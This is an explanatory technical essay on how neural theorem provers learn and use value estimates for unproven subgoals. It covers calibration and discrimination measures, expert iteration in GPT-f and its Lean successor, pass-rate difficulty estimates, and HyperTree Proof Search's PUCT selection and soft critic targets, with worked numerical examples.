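# Learned value estimates for unproven subgoals in neural theorem provers

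## Proof search, value estimates and calibration

A neural theorem prover uses a neural network to search for formal proofs, which are written in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. The network proposes steps, and a proof assistant such as Lean checks them and accepts or rejects each one. Few interesting theorems can be proved in a single step, so the prover breaks the statement into smaller statements, called subgoals, and works on those.

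A prover soon has far more open subgoals than it can pursue. Many provers therefore learn to estimate a value for each subgoal and use it to decide where to work next. Depending on the system, this value may be the probability of finding a proof, the number of steps or dollars still needed, or only a score for ranking. A bad estimate can only waste effort, either on a hopeless subgoal or by abandoning one that was nearly proved. It cannot make Lean accept a false theorem, because the proof checker does not use it.

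### A proof by induction

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux et al., 2022) opens with a small example about natural numbers: if n ≤ m, then n + k ≤ m + k. A proof in current Lean syntax follows.

```
example (n m k : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) : n + k ≤ m + k := by
  induction k with
  | zero => exact h
  | succ j ih =>
    apply Nat.succ_le_succ
    exact ih
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the hypothesis n ≤ m the name h. Everything after `by` is a series of tactics, which are commands that act on a goal. A goal is a statement still to be proved, together with the hypotheses available to prove it.

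The tactic `induction k` replaces the goal with two. The base case is n + 0 ≤ m + 0, which is the same as h because adding zero changes nothing, so `exact h` closes it. In the induction step, the goal is n + (j + 1) ≤ m + (j + 1), and there is a new hypothesis, ih, that n + j ≤ m + j. The tactic `apply Nat.succ_le_succ` uses a library lemma (if a ≤ b then a + 1 ≤ b + 1) to reduce this goal to n + j ≤ m + j, which is ih, so the proof is complete.

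Lean's language reference gives the general rule that a tactic either fails or succeeds with zero or more subgoals, and that proving all the subgoals proves the goal. A component called the kernel checks the assembled proof, so a bug in a tactic leads to a confusing error message rather than a false theorem.

The proof could instead have started with a tactic citing this fact from Lean's library, which would have finished it in one step. Induction on m also works but is clumsier. In the step from m to m + 1, the induction hypothesis covers only the case n ≤ m, so the proof has to treat n = m + 1 separately. Some moves make the goal unprovable. For example, Lean permits the tactic `clear h`, which deletes the hypothesis h and leaves the claim that n + k ≤ m + k for all n and m. This claim is false when n = 1 and m = 0.

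Provers often generate tactics that leave unprovable subgoals, and then spend much of their search on those subgoals. Lample and colleagues point to this as a difference from chess or Go, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game and exploring it may still give the program useful information.

The number of possible tactic sequences also grows exponentially with their length. If a network suggests eight tactics at every goal and each tactic leaves one subgoal, there are more than a billion sequences of ten tactics. Proofs can be much longer, and Lample and colleagues' prover needed 117 steps for one trigonometric identity.

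Every step takes computing time, and provers work within a budget, which is a limit on steps, time, tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes) or money. *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean* (Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites one system that solved the whole 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, for $50 per problem. The top entry on PutnamBench, a collection of formalised Putnam problems, reportedly cost over $40 per problem.

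*Planning to Hammer* (Zhang, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes Quarry, a prover for the proof assistant Rocq that estimates each lemma's difficulty from its form because trying to prove every lemma would take too long. Quarry asks a language model for several ways of splitting a theorem into lemmas, then passes the lemmas to CoqHammer, an automated tool that may run for 30 seconds on each. With ten minutes for the whole theorem, testing five candidate splits of four lemmas each could use up all the time before Quarry chose one. A split also fails if CoqHammer can't prove one of its lemmas, however easy the others are.

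### Policy, critic and the AND/OR graph

Neural theorem provers usually have two learned components, a policy and a critic. Given a goal, the policy proposes the next tactic, a set of lemmas, or a complete proof. The critic produces the value estimates. Lample and colleagues describe their critic as estimating "our ability to find a proof" for a goal, which depends on the prover as much as on the mathematics. The policy and critic may be one network with two kinds of output, as in their system.

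The record of the search is an AND/OR graph, which *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines as follows. Each goal is an OR node whose children are the alternative ways of proving it, called decompositions. Each decomposition is an AND node whose children are the subgoals it creates. A goal is solved once any one of its decompositions is solved, and a decomposition is solved only when all its subgoals are. A decomposition with no subgoals is therefore solved at once.

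In the example, the root goal n + k ≤ m + k has at least three decompositions. Citing the library theorem leaves no subgoals. Induction on k leaves two, and a proof through this branch needs both. Deleting h leaves one subgoal, which is false, so that branch can never contribute to a proof. A finished proof is a part of the graph that contains the root goal, one decomposition for each goal it includes, and every subgoal of those decompositions, with each path ending where nothing is left to prove. Lample and colleagues represent the same structure as a hypergraph, in which a tactic is an edge from one goal to a set of subgoals.

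### Truth, provability, solvability and remaining cost

A low value estimate may mean that the subgoal is probably false, that it is true but beyond the prover's reach, or that it is true and within reach but still many steps from a proof.

Truth belongs to the statement alone. A goal is true if its conclusion holds whenever its hypotheses do.

A statement is provable in a given formal system if any proof of it exists there, however long. For most competition problems truth and provability go together, but a true statement can be unprovable in a given system. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system containing a certain amount of arithmetic has statements that can be neither proved nor disproved in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives a natural example in Goodstein's theorem, which says that certain sequences of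 natural numbers always end at zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic, the standard axiom system for the natural numbers. The usual axioms of set theory also do not settle the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, and according to the encyclopedia there is no indication of whether it is true, false or neither.

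Such systems also have no general procedure for deciding whether a statement is provable. A program that lists all proofs will eventually reach a proof of any provable statement, but if none has appeared yet, it may be further down the list or may not exist. No critic, however well trained, can therefore correctly classify every statement as provable or unprovable.

Solvability is the probability that a particular prover finds a proof within a particular budget, so it can change when either the prover or the budget does. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that one small model solved 86.1% of a set of problems with 32 attempts at each, and 89.8% with 2,048. The larger budget raised the solve rate without changing whether any problem was provable. Jain and colleagues varied the prover instead, running two systems on the same 80 Putnam problems with the same underlying language model and $3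 per problem. One solved 96.3% (77 problems) and the other 80.0% (64). All 80 problems were provable, because they had been selected by how much an earlier system spent on solving them.

Even for one prover, a solvability figure means little without a stated budget. If each attempt at a lemma independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. Real attempts are not quite independent, since a prover that has failed ten times in the same way will probably do so again. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues therefore re-estimate the chance of success after each failure, using features such as how varied the error messages have been.

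The proof length or search effort remaining for a subgoal need not track its solvability. A long routine calculation may take a lot of computation but be nearly certain to succeed, while a one-line proof may depend on a trick that the policy almost never proposes. Length and search effort also differ, because finding a short proof can take a lot of searching.

The prover built by Rögnvaldsson and colleagues separately estimates q, the probability that one more attempt succeeds, and c, the cost of that attempt. It continues only if q − λc is above zero, where the constant λ sets how much success probability a unit of cost is worth. Other systems combine several judgments in one number. *VERITAS* (2026) prompts a language model critic for the probability that a partial proof can be completed "in a few more steps", with 0 if the remaining goal is false and a low value if the goal is no simpler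 than the original theorem. An answer of 0.1 could then reflect doubt about whether the goal is true, confidence that it is true but ten steps away, or a lack of visible progress. The number may work well for choosing what to try next, but nobody could infer from it how likely the goal is to be true.

### Calibration

Calibration is a standard test of whether a value estimate meant as a probability can be taken literally. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a forecast calibrated if the events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. If the value estimates are calibrated, the prover proves about 80% of the goals rated about 0.8. Formally, let Y = 1 if the prover proves the goal within its budget and Y = 0 if not. Calibration requires P(Y = 1 | rating = p) = p for every rating p that occurs.

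Suppose a critic rates ten goals and the prover then spends its full budget on each. The ratings and outcomes here are invented. The last two columns show the effect of halving every rating.

| Goal | Rating | Proved? | Squared error | Halved rating | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| C | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
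| D | 0.8 | yes | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.8 | no | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| F | 0.2 | yes | 0.64 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| G | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| H | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| I | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| J | 0.2 | no | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 5 of 10 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.245 |

The original ratings match the outcomes exactly, because the prover proved four of the five goals rated 0.8 and one of the five rated 0.2. Expected calibration error measures how far ratings are from outcomes. To calculate it, we sort the goals into bins by rating, take the gap in each bin between the average rating and the share proved, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of goals. The error is 0 for the original ratings and ½ × |0.8 − 0.4| + ½ × |0.2 − 0.1| = 0.25 for the halved ratings.

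Measured calibration error depends on how the goals are binned. If a critic rated five goals 0.8 and five 0.2, but one of the first group and four of the second were proved, a single bin holding all ten would show an average rating of 0.5, a success rate of 0.5 and no error. Two bins, one for each rating, would show an error of 0.6. Dimitriadis and colleagues found a similar problem in real rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, where going from 9 bins to 10 or 11 drastically changed the reliability diagram. Small samples can also mislead. If the true success rate were 0.5, a sample of five goals would still yield four or more proofs almost 19% of the time.

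The Brier score does not use bins. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the rating and y is 1 for a proved goal and 0 for an unproved one, so lower is better. The original ratings score 0.16 and the halved ones 0.245. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster minimizes the expected score only by reporting the true probability. For a goal with a true solvability of 0.8, the expected score is 0.16 at a rating of 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.4.

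### Discrimination

A calibrated critic can still be useless for choosing which goal to try first. If a prover proves five of ten goals, a critic that rated all ten 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings give no reason to try one goal before another. Such a critic lacks discrimination, the ability to rate the goals that get proved above those that do not.

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen proved goal has a higher rating than a randomly chosen unproved one, with ties counting half. The table has five proved goals and five unproved ones, which makes 25 pairs. In 16 of them the proved goal has the higher rating, in 8 the two are tied, and in one (F against E) the order is wrong. The AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

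Halving every rating leaves all 25 comparisons unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.80. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling preserves AUROC, and notes that it can change the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues split the Brier score into miscalibration minus discrimination plus the inherent uncertainty of the outcomes. Halving the ratings increases only the miscalibration term, which raises the score from 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16 to 0.085 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.245.

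Whether that damage matters depends on how the prover uses the estimates. Halving them all changes nothing if the prover only works through open goals from the highest estimate down. If it compares each estimate with a threshold, halving can make it give up on a goal too soon. Under Rögnvaldsson and colleagues' rule, with λc at 0.15, a goal with a q of 0.2 gets another attempt, but the same goal with q halved to 0.1 does not. Halving can also mislead a prover that multiplies estimates to judge a whole decomposition. Two independent subgoals rated 0.8 each have a joint chance of 0.64, which is better than a rival decomposition with one subgoal rated 0.6. After halving, the values are 0.16 and 0.3, so the prover picks the wrong decomposition.

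HyperTree Proof Search assigns a probability to each subgoal, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof estimates the remaining proof length, and the language-model provers of 2026 use prices, difficulty scores and stated probabilities. For each system, the question is which of the four quantities its numbers estimate, and how well.

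## Expert iteration: learning from which goals were proved

Training a critic requires examples of both success and failure, but libraries of formal proofs contain only successes. Every goal in a finished proof has been proved, and mathematicians rarely publish the subgoals they gave up on. The failures have to come from a machine, so the usual method is to let a prover search, record which goals it proved, and train it on that record.

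### Forerunners

*Holophrasm* (Whalen, 2016) is a prover for Metamath, a formal language in which every proof step applies an earlier theorem after substituting expressions for its variables. Its critic, the payoff network, estimated the probability that a goal was provable from the available hypotheses. Whalen used 587,000 goals from human proofs as positive examples. The negative examples were 960,000 subgoals resulting from steps proposed by the prover's other networks, none of them equivalent to a positive example. The payoff network classified 77.6% of test goals correctly, compared with 62.1% for always predicting "not provable".

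Nobody had tried to prove the negative examples, so a negative label meant only that the goal did not appear in the human proofs. *Learning to Prove Theorems by Learning to Generate Theorems* (2020) describes the payoff as the probability that an expression appears in the target theorem's proof. On that reading, a subgoal that is easy to prove but does not help prove the theorem should get a low payoff. Holophrasm proved 388 of 2,720 test theorems, and it never trained on data from its own searches.

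In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues trained value estimates on the results of their prover's own searches. The prover, rlCoP, assumes that the conjecture is false and extends a tree of formulas, called a tableau, until every branch contains a contradiction. During a search it periodically commits to one inference. They labelled the states at these points 0 if the search failed and 0.99^d if it succeeded, where d was the number of inferences left to the finished proof. A state ten inferences from the end got 0.90 and a state a hundred away got 0.37, so the label combined success with remaining length. They fitted decision trees to these labels, searched again with the new estimates, and repeated the process.

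Before any learning, rlCoP proved 770 of 2,003 problems. In its best round, it proved 856 with a learned value alone, 1,087 with a learned policy alone and 1,235 with both. The value estimates helped little without a good policy, but adding them to the learned policy yielded 148 more proofs. In a separate test on 3,252 unseen problems, the trained prover solved 1,624, 42.1% more than a conventional prover given the same number of inferences.

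### GPT-f and the outcome target

*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) introduced GPT-f, a language model that generates Metamath proof steps. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it can apply the transitivity of equality with 4 + 1 as the middle term. This leaves two subgoals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second follows from the definition of 5. If the model used 4 + 2 as the middle term instead, Metamath would still accept the step, but both subgoals would be false.

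GPT-f uses best-first search. It keeps a queue of open goals that starts with only the theorem. In each expansion, it takes the goal with the highest priority, samples 32 possible steps from the model, discards the invalid ones and adds the subgoals of the rest to the queue. In the standard set-up, a search ends after 128 expansions, and each theorem gets four searches.

Before GPT-f had a critic, a goal's priority was the sum of the log-probabilities of the steps leading to it, which orders goals by the product of the probabilities. A goal reached by two steps with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has a product of 0.1, so the search expands it after a goal reached by one step with probability 0.3. Every further step lowers the priority, so the search tends to spread out near the root. This priority measures how likely the model is to generate the steps leading to a goal, but it doesn't estimate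 whether the goal can be proved.

Polu and Sutskever therefore trained the same model to predict outcomes. After a search, they labeled each goal it had produced P if the search had proved it, even if the goal wasn't part of the final proof, and N otherwise. The model learned to predict the letter from the goal, and the probability it gave to P became the goal's value estimate. To rank goals in the queue, GPT-f multiplied the estimates of all subgoals created by the same step.

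The whole procedure is a form of expert iteration:

1. Train the model on the steps of human proofs.
2. Search for proofs of the training theorems, using log-probability as the priority.
3. Label the goals from these searches P or N, and label the goals in human proofs P.
4. Retrain the model on all the proofs and labelled goals collected so far.
5. Search again with the new value estimates as the priority, and return to step 3.

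If one search proved a goal and another did not, the goal kept the label P. The label therefore records whether any search so far has proved the goal, not the chance that the next one will. If a goal turns up in 20 independent searches and has a 10% chance of being proved in each, the probability that it ends up labelled P is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A critic could fit such labels perfectly and still greatly overestimate the chance of proving the goal in a single search.

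Polu and Sutskever compared the full procedure with a version that retrained the policy on new proofs but had no value estimates. The table gives the share of about 1,000 validation theorems that each version proved.

| Model size | At the start | Round 1, policy only | Round 1, policy and value | Round 2, policy only | Round 2, policy and value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.79% | 38.17% | 39.27% | 38.34% | 40.70% |
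| 700 million parameters | 42.56% | 42.23% | 44.59% | 43.15% | 47.21% |

Value estimates improved the larger model's result by 2.4 percentage points in round 1 and 4.1 in round 2. The round 1 figure better isolates their effect, since the versions with and without them had both learned from searches by the same starting model. By round 2 the value-guided prover had also been collecting its own proofs, so some of its lead may come from better training data for the policy.

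GPT-f's best-known result, proving 56.22% of test theorems compared with 21.16% for the previous best system, also used a much larger search budget. Polu and Sutskever doubled the number of expansions and made 32 attempts per theorem. With that number of expansions, increasing the attempts from four to 32 raised the same model's result on the validation theorems from 47.29% to 56.50%.

The loop was also fragile because overfitting to the training theorems hurt it dramatically. Polu and Sutskever suspected that the model had become too optimistic about those theorems and explored less. They stopped each training run once the validation loss reached its minimum.

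### Proof size as the target

*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) moved the method to Lean and replaced the letters P and N with a proof size, counted in tactics. It sorted goals into 11 buckets. Bucket 0 was for goals that the search had not proved, and bucket 1 was for goals with proofs of more than 20 tactics. Goals with shorter proofs were spread evenly over buckets 2 to 10, with the shortest proofs in bucket 10.

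Given a goal g, the model assigns a probability p_b(g) to each bucket b. A weighted average turns these into one number between 0 and 1:

v(g) = (1/10) × Σ b · p_b(g)

Polu and colleagues' formula divides by the number of buckets, which is 11. But in their example, a goal certain to be in bucket 10 has a value of 1, which requires dividing by 10. Either divisor gives the same ranking of goals.

A doubtful goal and one with a long proof can have the same average value. If the model gives a goal a 50% chance of being in bucket 0 and a 50% chance of being in bucket 10, its value is 0.5. A goal that is certain to be in bucket 5, with a proof of about a dozen tactics, also has a value of 0.5. Under GPT-f's target, the estimates would have been 0.5 and 1. The new value favours goals that are likely to have short proofs, as Polu and colleagues intended, but it doesn't measure solvability or proof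 length separately.

Changing the target made little measurable difference. With one attempt per theorem, the prover proved 56.3% of held-out theorems from Lean's mathematical library with proof sizes as the target and 55.6% with outcomes. On the 244 validation problems of miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems, it proved 28.5% and 28.3%, a gap of less than one problem. Lample and colleagues later compared GPT-f-style labels with softer ones.

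Polu and colleagues first trained a base model on human tactics and had it search once for a proof of each of about 25,000 library theorems. They discarded the failed searches. From the successful ones, they took new proofs to train the policy and goals to train the critic, labeling proved goals by proof size and putting unproved goals in bucket 0. They fine-tuned the base model on this data to get model 1, which searched for proofs of the same theorems. They then added its successful searches to the earlier ones and fine-tuned the base model again, this time on the combined data, to get model 2. When several searches had proved the same goal, they used the shortest proof to set its size.

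The base model proved 46.7% of held-out library theorems, model 1 proved 56.3% and model 9 proved 62.6%. On the miniF2F validation problems, model 1 showed no comparable gain over the base model's 28.4%, and model 9 reached only 31.3%. Polu and colleagues then added 5,600 generated inequalities and 327 hand-formalised exercises to the training statements, without proofs, which raised the miniF2F validation result to 33.6%. As a control, they kept sampling from model 1 without retraining it. Expert iteration eventually proved six inequalities at the hardest level, while sampling alone proved none.

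The final model solved 36.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 64 attempts per problem. In 2026, the largest *Pythagoras-Prover* model solved 93.03% with 2,048 attempts per problem, sampling complete proofs independently.

### Why the target moves

A label shows whether a particular prover proved a goal, but the next round of training replaces that prover. Suppose the round 1 prover can prove 20 of every 100 goals of some kind, so the critic learns to rate them 0.2. Retraining also improves the policy, and if the new prover can prove 50 of every 100, the critic's ratings are already 0.3 too low when the prover starts using them. New searches provide up-to-date labels, but training on them changes the prover again.

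In Polu and colleagues' experiment, the number of training theorems proved rose from 17,390 in round 1 to 19,476 in round 9, so more than 2,000 went from unproved to proved. The average proof length fell from 4.8 tactics to 4.0, even though the newly proved theorems were probably harder than the rest. Many of the proof sizes recorded in round 1 must therefore have been too large for the round 9 prover.

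GPT-f and its successor changed old labels only from unproved to proved, or from a longer proof to a shorter one. This works if a new prover can prove everything its predecessors could, but provers also lose abilities. For example, Kaliszyk and colleagues' prover solved 1,624 test problems in round 5 and 1,586 in round 6. A goal that later searches never reach also keeps its old label, however much the prover has changed.

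An experiment by Kaliszyk and colleagues suggests that value estimates are partly tied to the prover they were trained with. Their prover solved 1,235 problems with its own value function, but 1,144 when they replaced that function with the best one from the runs without a learned policy. Some of the loss may be because those runs had found fewer proofs to learn from.

Later researchers have tried to keep their provers' training data recent. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, trained their prover on proofs from only the last three rounds, and occasionally retrained it on everything to restore forgotten skills. The prover in *Compile to Compress* (2026) repairs its own failed proofs. Its failures change in kind once it starts making repairs, so it trains on new ones as it goes. Labels should go out of date more slowly as a prover's progress slows. *OptProver* (2026), for example, reports its largest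 gain in the first round of expert iteration and smaller gains after that.

### Pass rates as difficulty estimates

Dong and Ma's prover writes whole proofs and has no critic for subgoals, but it still needs to estimate how hard its training statements are. It learns little from statements it always proves, and it has no correct proof to learn from for those it never proves. It estimates difficulty by the pass rate, the share of attempts at a statement that succeed. The pass rate directly measures how likely a single attempt is to succeed. Because it requires many attempts at the same statement, it is better suited to choosing training material than to choosing among new subgoals during a search.

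In STP, one language model has two roles. As conjecturer, it writes new statements related to theorems it has already proved. As prover, it makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each unproved statement in the dataset. The conjecturer trains on conjectures with a pass rate above zero and no higher than 1/4 (one to eight successes in 32). The prover trains on correct proofs of statements with a pass rate below 1/2. As the prover improves, conjectures that were once hard exceed these limits and drop out of training, so the difficulty rises.

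The prover could learn far more from the conjectures than from the original dataset. At one point in a run with the proof assistant Isabelle, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the dataset's unproved statements were correct, whereas the prover solved at least 47% of the generated conjectures. In Lean, STP eventually proved 28.5% of the about 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for earlier work using expert iteration.

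Some provers use records of which theorems they have proved alongside a critic. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a tree-search prover that does this. After some initial attempts at each training theorem, it gives less weight to theorems it has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved.

Pass rates from few attempts are noisy. A prover with a 2% chance of proving a statement on each attempt will fail all of 32 attempts about 52% of the time, and one with a 10% chance will fail all of eight attempts about 43% of the time. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) uses (m + 1)/(n + 2) instead of m/n, where m is the number of successes in n attempts. This is the Bayesian estimate if every success rate was equally likely beforehand. After eight attempts, the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0 if all failed, and 0.9 instead of 1 if all succeeded. The system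 uses the estimate to find theorems that it has proved before but cannot prove reliably, and makes them available as lemmas.

A conjecturer can lower its statements' pass rate simply by making them convoluted, so a low pass rate does not make a statement worth learning from. Dong and Ma guard against this by removing conjectures whose proofs are short relative to their statements. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) ran the training for much longer and found that the problem grew. Its conjecturer's reward is 1 − s, where s is the pass rate over eight attempts. The reward is zero if every attempt failed or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of its batch. With this reward alone, more than 80% of the conjectures eventually had conclusions that joined several claims with "or", and they did little to help the prover with problems it had not yet solved.

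As a remedy, Bailey and colleagues multiplied the reward by a language model's score for how clear the conjecture is and how relevant it is to an unsolved problem. They estimated that, with this change, the share of training problems solved would level off 7% higher than with reinforcement learning alone.

Pass rates also depend on the particular prover. *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers* (2026) rates a theorem's difficulty for one prover by how many of four baselines from other models solve it. With proof skeletons, the prover solved a net 17 more theorems on miniF2F, 15 of which at least three of the four baselines already solved. The prover had been failing on these because its attempts were too alike, not because the theorems were especially hard. Pooling results from several provers measures a theorem's difficulty more fairly, but predicts less accurately whether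 a given prover will succeed.

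## HyperTree Proof Search: a probability for each subgoal

Measuring a pass rate for each of the thousands of subgoals that appear during a search would take too long. HyperTree Proof Search (HTPS), which Lample and colleagues developed mainly at Meta AI in 2022, instead starts with a neural network's quick estimate for each subgoal and revises it as the search continues. Their prover, Evariste, works in Metamath, in Lean and in Equations, a small environment they built for proving equalities and inequalities with elementary rules.

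GPT-f expanded one goal at a time, and Lample and colleagues point out that it could jump back and forth between unrelated partial proofs. HTPS picks a whole candidate proof, expands all of its open subgoals together, and uses the results to update the value of every step above them.

### The critic

Evariste's policy and critic are the same network. To get a tactic, the prover gives the network a goal and lets it write one token at a time. To get a value estimate, it starts the output with a special token and then allows only two continuations, PROVABLE and UNPROVABLE. The value is the probability of the first:

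c(g) = P(PROVABLE | g)

Suppose the network assigns PROVABLE a probability of 0.3 and UNPROVABLE 0.1 when it can choose from its whole vocabulary. Restricting the choice to these two tokens rescales their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so the goal's value is 0.75.

Lample and colleagues describe the number as the likelihood that the goal will be solved, although the token names refer to provability.

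In Lean, the critic sometimes has to rate several goals as one. A tactic may reduce a ≤ c to the two subgoals a ≤ ?b and ?b ≤ c, where ?b is a blank to fill in later. The prover can't solve these separately, because a choice of ?b that makes the first one easy may make the second one false. Evariste therefore splits subgoals only when they share no blank.

### Selection, expansion and back-propagation

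For each goal g and each tactic t available there, the search keeps two totals. N(g, t) is the number of times it has selected t at g, and W(g, t) is the sum of the values that came back from those visits. Their ratio is the tactic's average value:

Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t)

If the same goal turns up in two places, both share one record.

Each round of the search has three steps, the first of which is selection. The search starts at the theorem and chooses the tactic with the highest score. It then chooses a tactic for each of the resulting subgoals, and continues until it reaches goals that it has already solved or has not yet expanded. This gives a partial proof tree. The goals at the ends of its branches are called leaves, and proving all the open leaves would complete a proof of the theorem.

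HyperTree Proof Search differs from the tree search in chess and Go programs mainly in that it follows every subgoal at once, rather than a single line of play. Theorem proving can fit the single-line pattern if an imaginary opponent picks the hardest subgoal each time, an approach that Whalen's Holophrasm explored. Lample and colleagues objected that such a search can neglect a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible. Following all the subgoals was feasible for them because most tactics create only one or two.

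To score tactics, HTPS uses a formula called PUCT, taken from Google DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero:

score(g, t) = Q(g, t) + k · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

Here P(t | g) is the probability that the policy gives to tactic t, N(g) is the total number of visits to g's tactics, and k is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours tactics that have returned high values. The second favours tactics that have a high probability under the policy and few visits. An untried tactic has no average, so the search sets its Q to 0.5. A tactic that already proves the goal has a Q of 1.

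Lample and colleagues got better results with PUCT on Metamath and Lean, and with a related rule on Equations. The related rule maximizes the average value while penalizing departures from the policy.

In the second step, expansion, the policy samples between 8 and 48 tactics for each open leaf, and the proof assistant runs them. The search discards rejected tactics, and if several valid ones lead to the same subgoals, it keeps only one. It then marks the goals that are now solved. A goal counts as invalid, though it may still be true, if every sampled tactic either was rejected or leads to an invalid subgoal. Any other goal remains open.

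The search deletes tactics that lead to invalid goals. It also deletes a tactic if selecting it would lead back to a goal higher up the same branch, although this occasionally removes a valid proof.

The third step, back-propagation, starts by giving each leaf a value v: 1 if it is solved, 0 if it is invalid, and the critic's estimate c(g) if it is open. The value of a goal higher up is the product of the values of its subgoals, which treats their chances of being solved as independent:

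v(g) = v(g₁) × v(g₂) × … × v(gₙ)

For every goal and selected tactic in the partial tree, the search then adds 1 to N(g, t) and v(g) to W(g, t). The three steps repeat until the search proves the theorem or uses up its budget. In the evaluations, the budget was 5,000 expansions in Lean and 10,000 in Metamath.

### A worked example

Lample and colleagues illustrate one round with a theorem g that has three tactics. Tactic t₀ leaves the subgoal g₅, t₁ leaves g₀ and g₁, and t₂ leaves g₆ and g₇. The search has tried t₀ and t₁ once each, with values of 0.3 and 0.5, and has not tried t₂.

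In this round it selects t₁. The tactic it selects for g₀ leaves g₂ and g₃, and the one for g₁ leaves g₄, so the partial tree has three open leaves. When the search expands them, one of the new tactics proves g₂ outright. The critic rates g₃ at 0.1 and g₄ at 0.4. The values then go up the tree:

- v(g₀) = v(g₂) × v(g₃) = 1 × 0.1 = 0.1
- v(g₁) = v(g₄) = 0.4
- v(g) = v(g₀) × v(g₁) = 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04

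At the root, N(g, t₁) rises from 1 to 2 and W(g, t₁) from 0.5 to 0.54, so Q(g, t₁) falls from 0.5 to 0.27. Although the search proved a subgoal in this round, the average value of t₁ is now below the 0.3 of t₀ because the two remaining subgoals look much harder than the first visit to t₁ had suggested.

The example does not include policy probabilities. If they are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and k is 1, the scores are as follows.

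| Tactic | Policy probability | Q before | Score before | Q after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| t₁ | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| t₂ | 0.2 | 0.50 (default) | 0.78 | 0.50 (default) | 0.85 |

The next round therefore selects t₂, although the critic has never rated its subgoals. The default of 0.5 is higher than the 0.04 returned for t₁, and products of several estimates are often as small as 0.04. When k is small, the search tries every tactic for a goal before returning to any whose average is below 0.5.

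In practice, the search selects several partial trees before expanding any, so that the network can process many goals together. Each pending selection counts as a visit with a value of 0. After selecting t₁ in the example, the search would temporarily treat t₁'s average as 0.5 / 2 = 0.25 and its score as 0.53, so the second tree in the batch would go through t₂.

### Soft and hard targets

Each finished search provides training examples for the critic, whether or not it proved the theorem. Solved goals get a target of 1 and invalid goals a target of 0. GPT-f would also have labelled every open goal as a failure. Lample and colleagues instead use the value that the search itself had arrived at:

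target(g) = W(g, t\*) / N(g, t\*)

where t\* is the tactic that the selection rule prefers at g. If the search visited that tactic 20 times and the values added up to 6, the target is 0.3. Open goals with few visits are left out of the training data. Lample and colleagues call the alternative, in which every open goal gets 0, a hard critic, so the averaged values are usually described as soft targets.

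A soft target combines the critic's earlier estimates with what the search has found since. Suppose the critic rates a goal 0.6, but every tactic the search tries there leaves a subgoal rated near 0.1. The average falls well below 0.6, and training then lowers the critic's estimate for similar goals. This correction is less reliable when the search has neither solved nor ruled out anything below the goal, because the target then consists entirely of the critic's ratings of other open goals, including any errors in them.

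The critic learns different estimates from soft and hard targets. Its training loss is lowest when its estimate equals the average target of the goals it cannot distinguish. Suppose training includes 100 such goals, of which 30 are solved, 20 are invalid and 50 are open with an average search value of 0.2. The best estimate is (30 + 50 × 0.2) / 100 = 0.40 with soft targets and 30 / 100 = 0.30 with hard targets.

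The hard estimate of 0.30 matches the share of goals that those searches proved, so by that measure it is better calibrated than the estimate of 0.40. But a search may leave a subgoal open because it used its budget on other branches, or because it proved the theorem another way and stopped. The hard estimate therefore probably understates how often the prover would succeed if it concentrated on one of these goals. The higher estimate allows for this to some extent, but the extra 0.10 is not based on an observed success rate.

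### Online training

The policy learns only from successful searches. From each one, Evariste extracts a minimal proof, usually the one with the fewest steps, and trains the policy on that proof's tactics. Before this stage, the policy has learned from human proofs in Metamath and Lean and from generated proofs in Equations, while the critic starts untrained.

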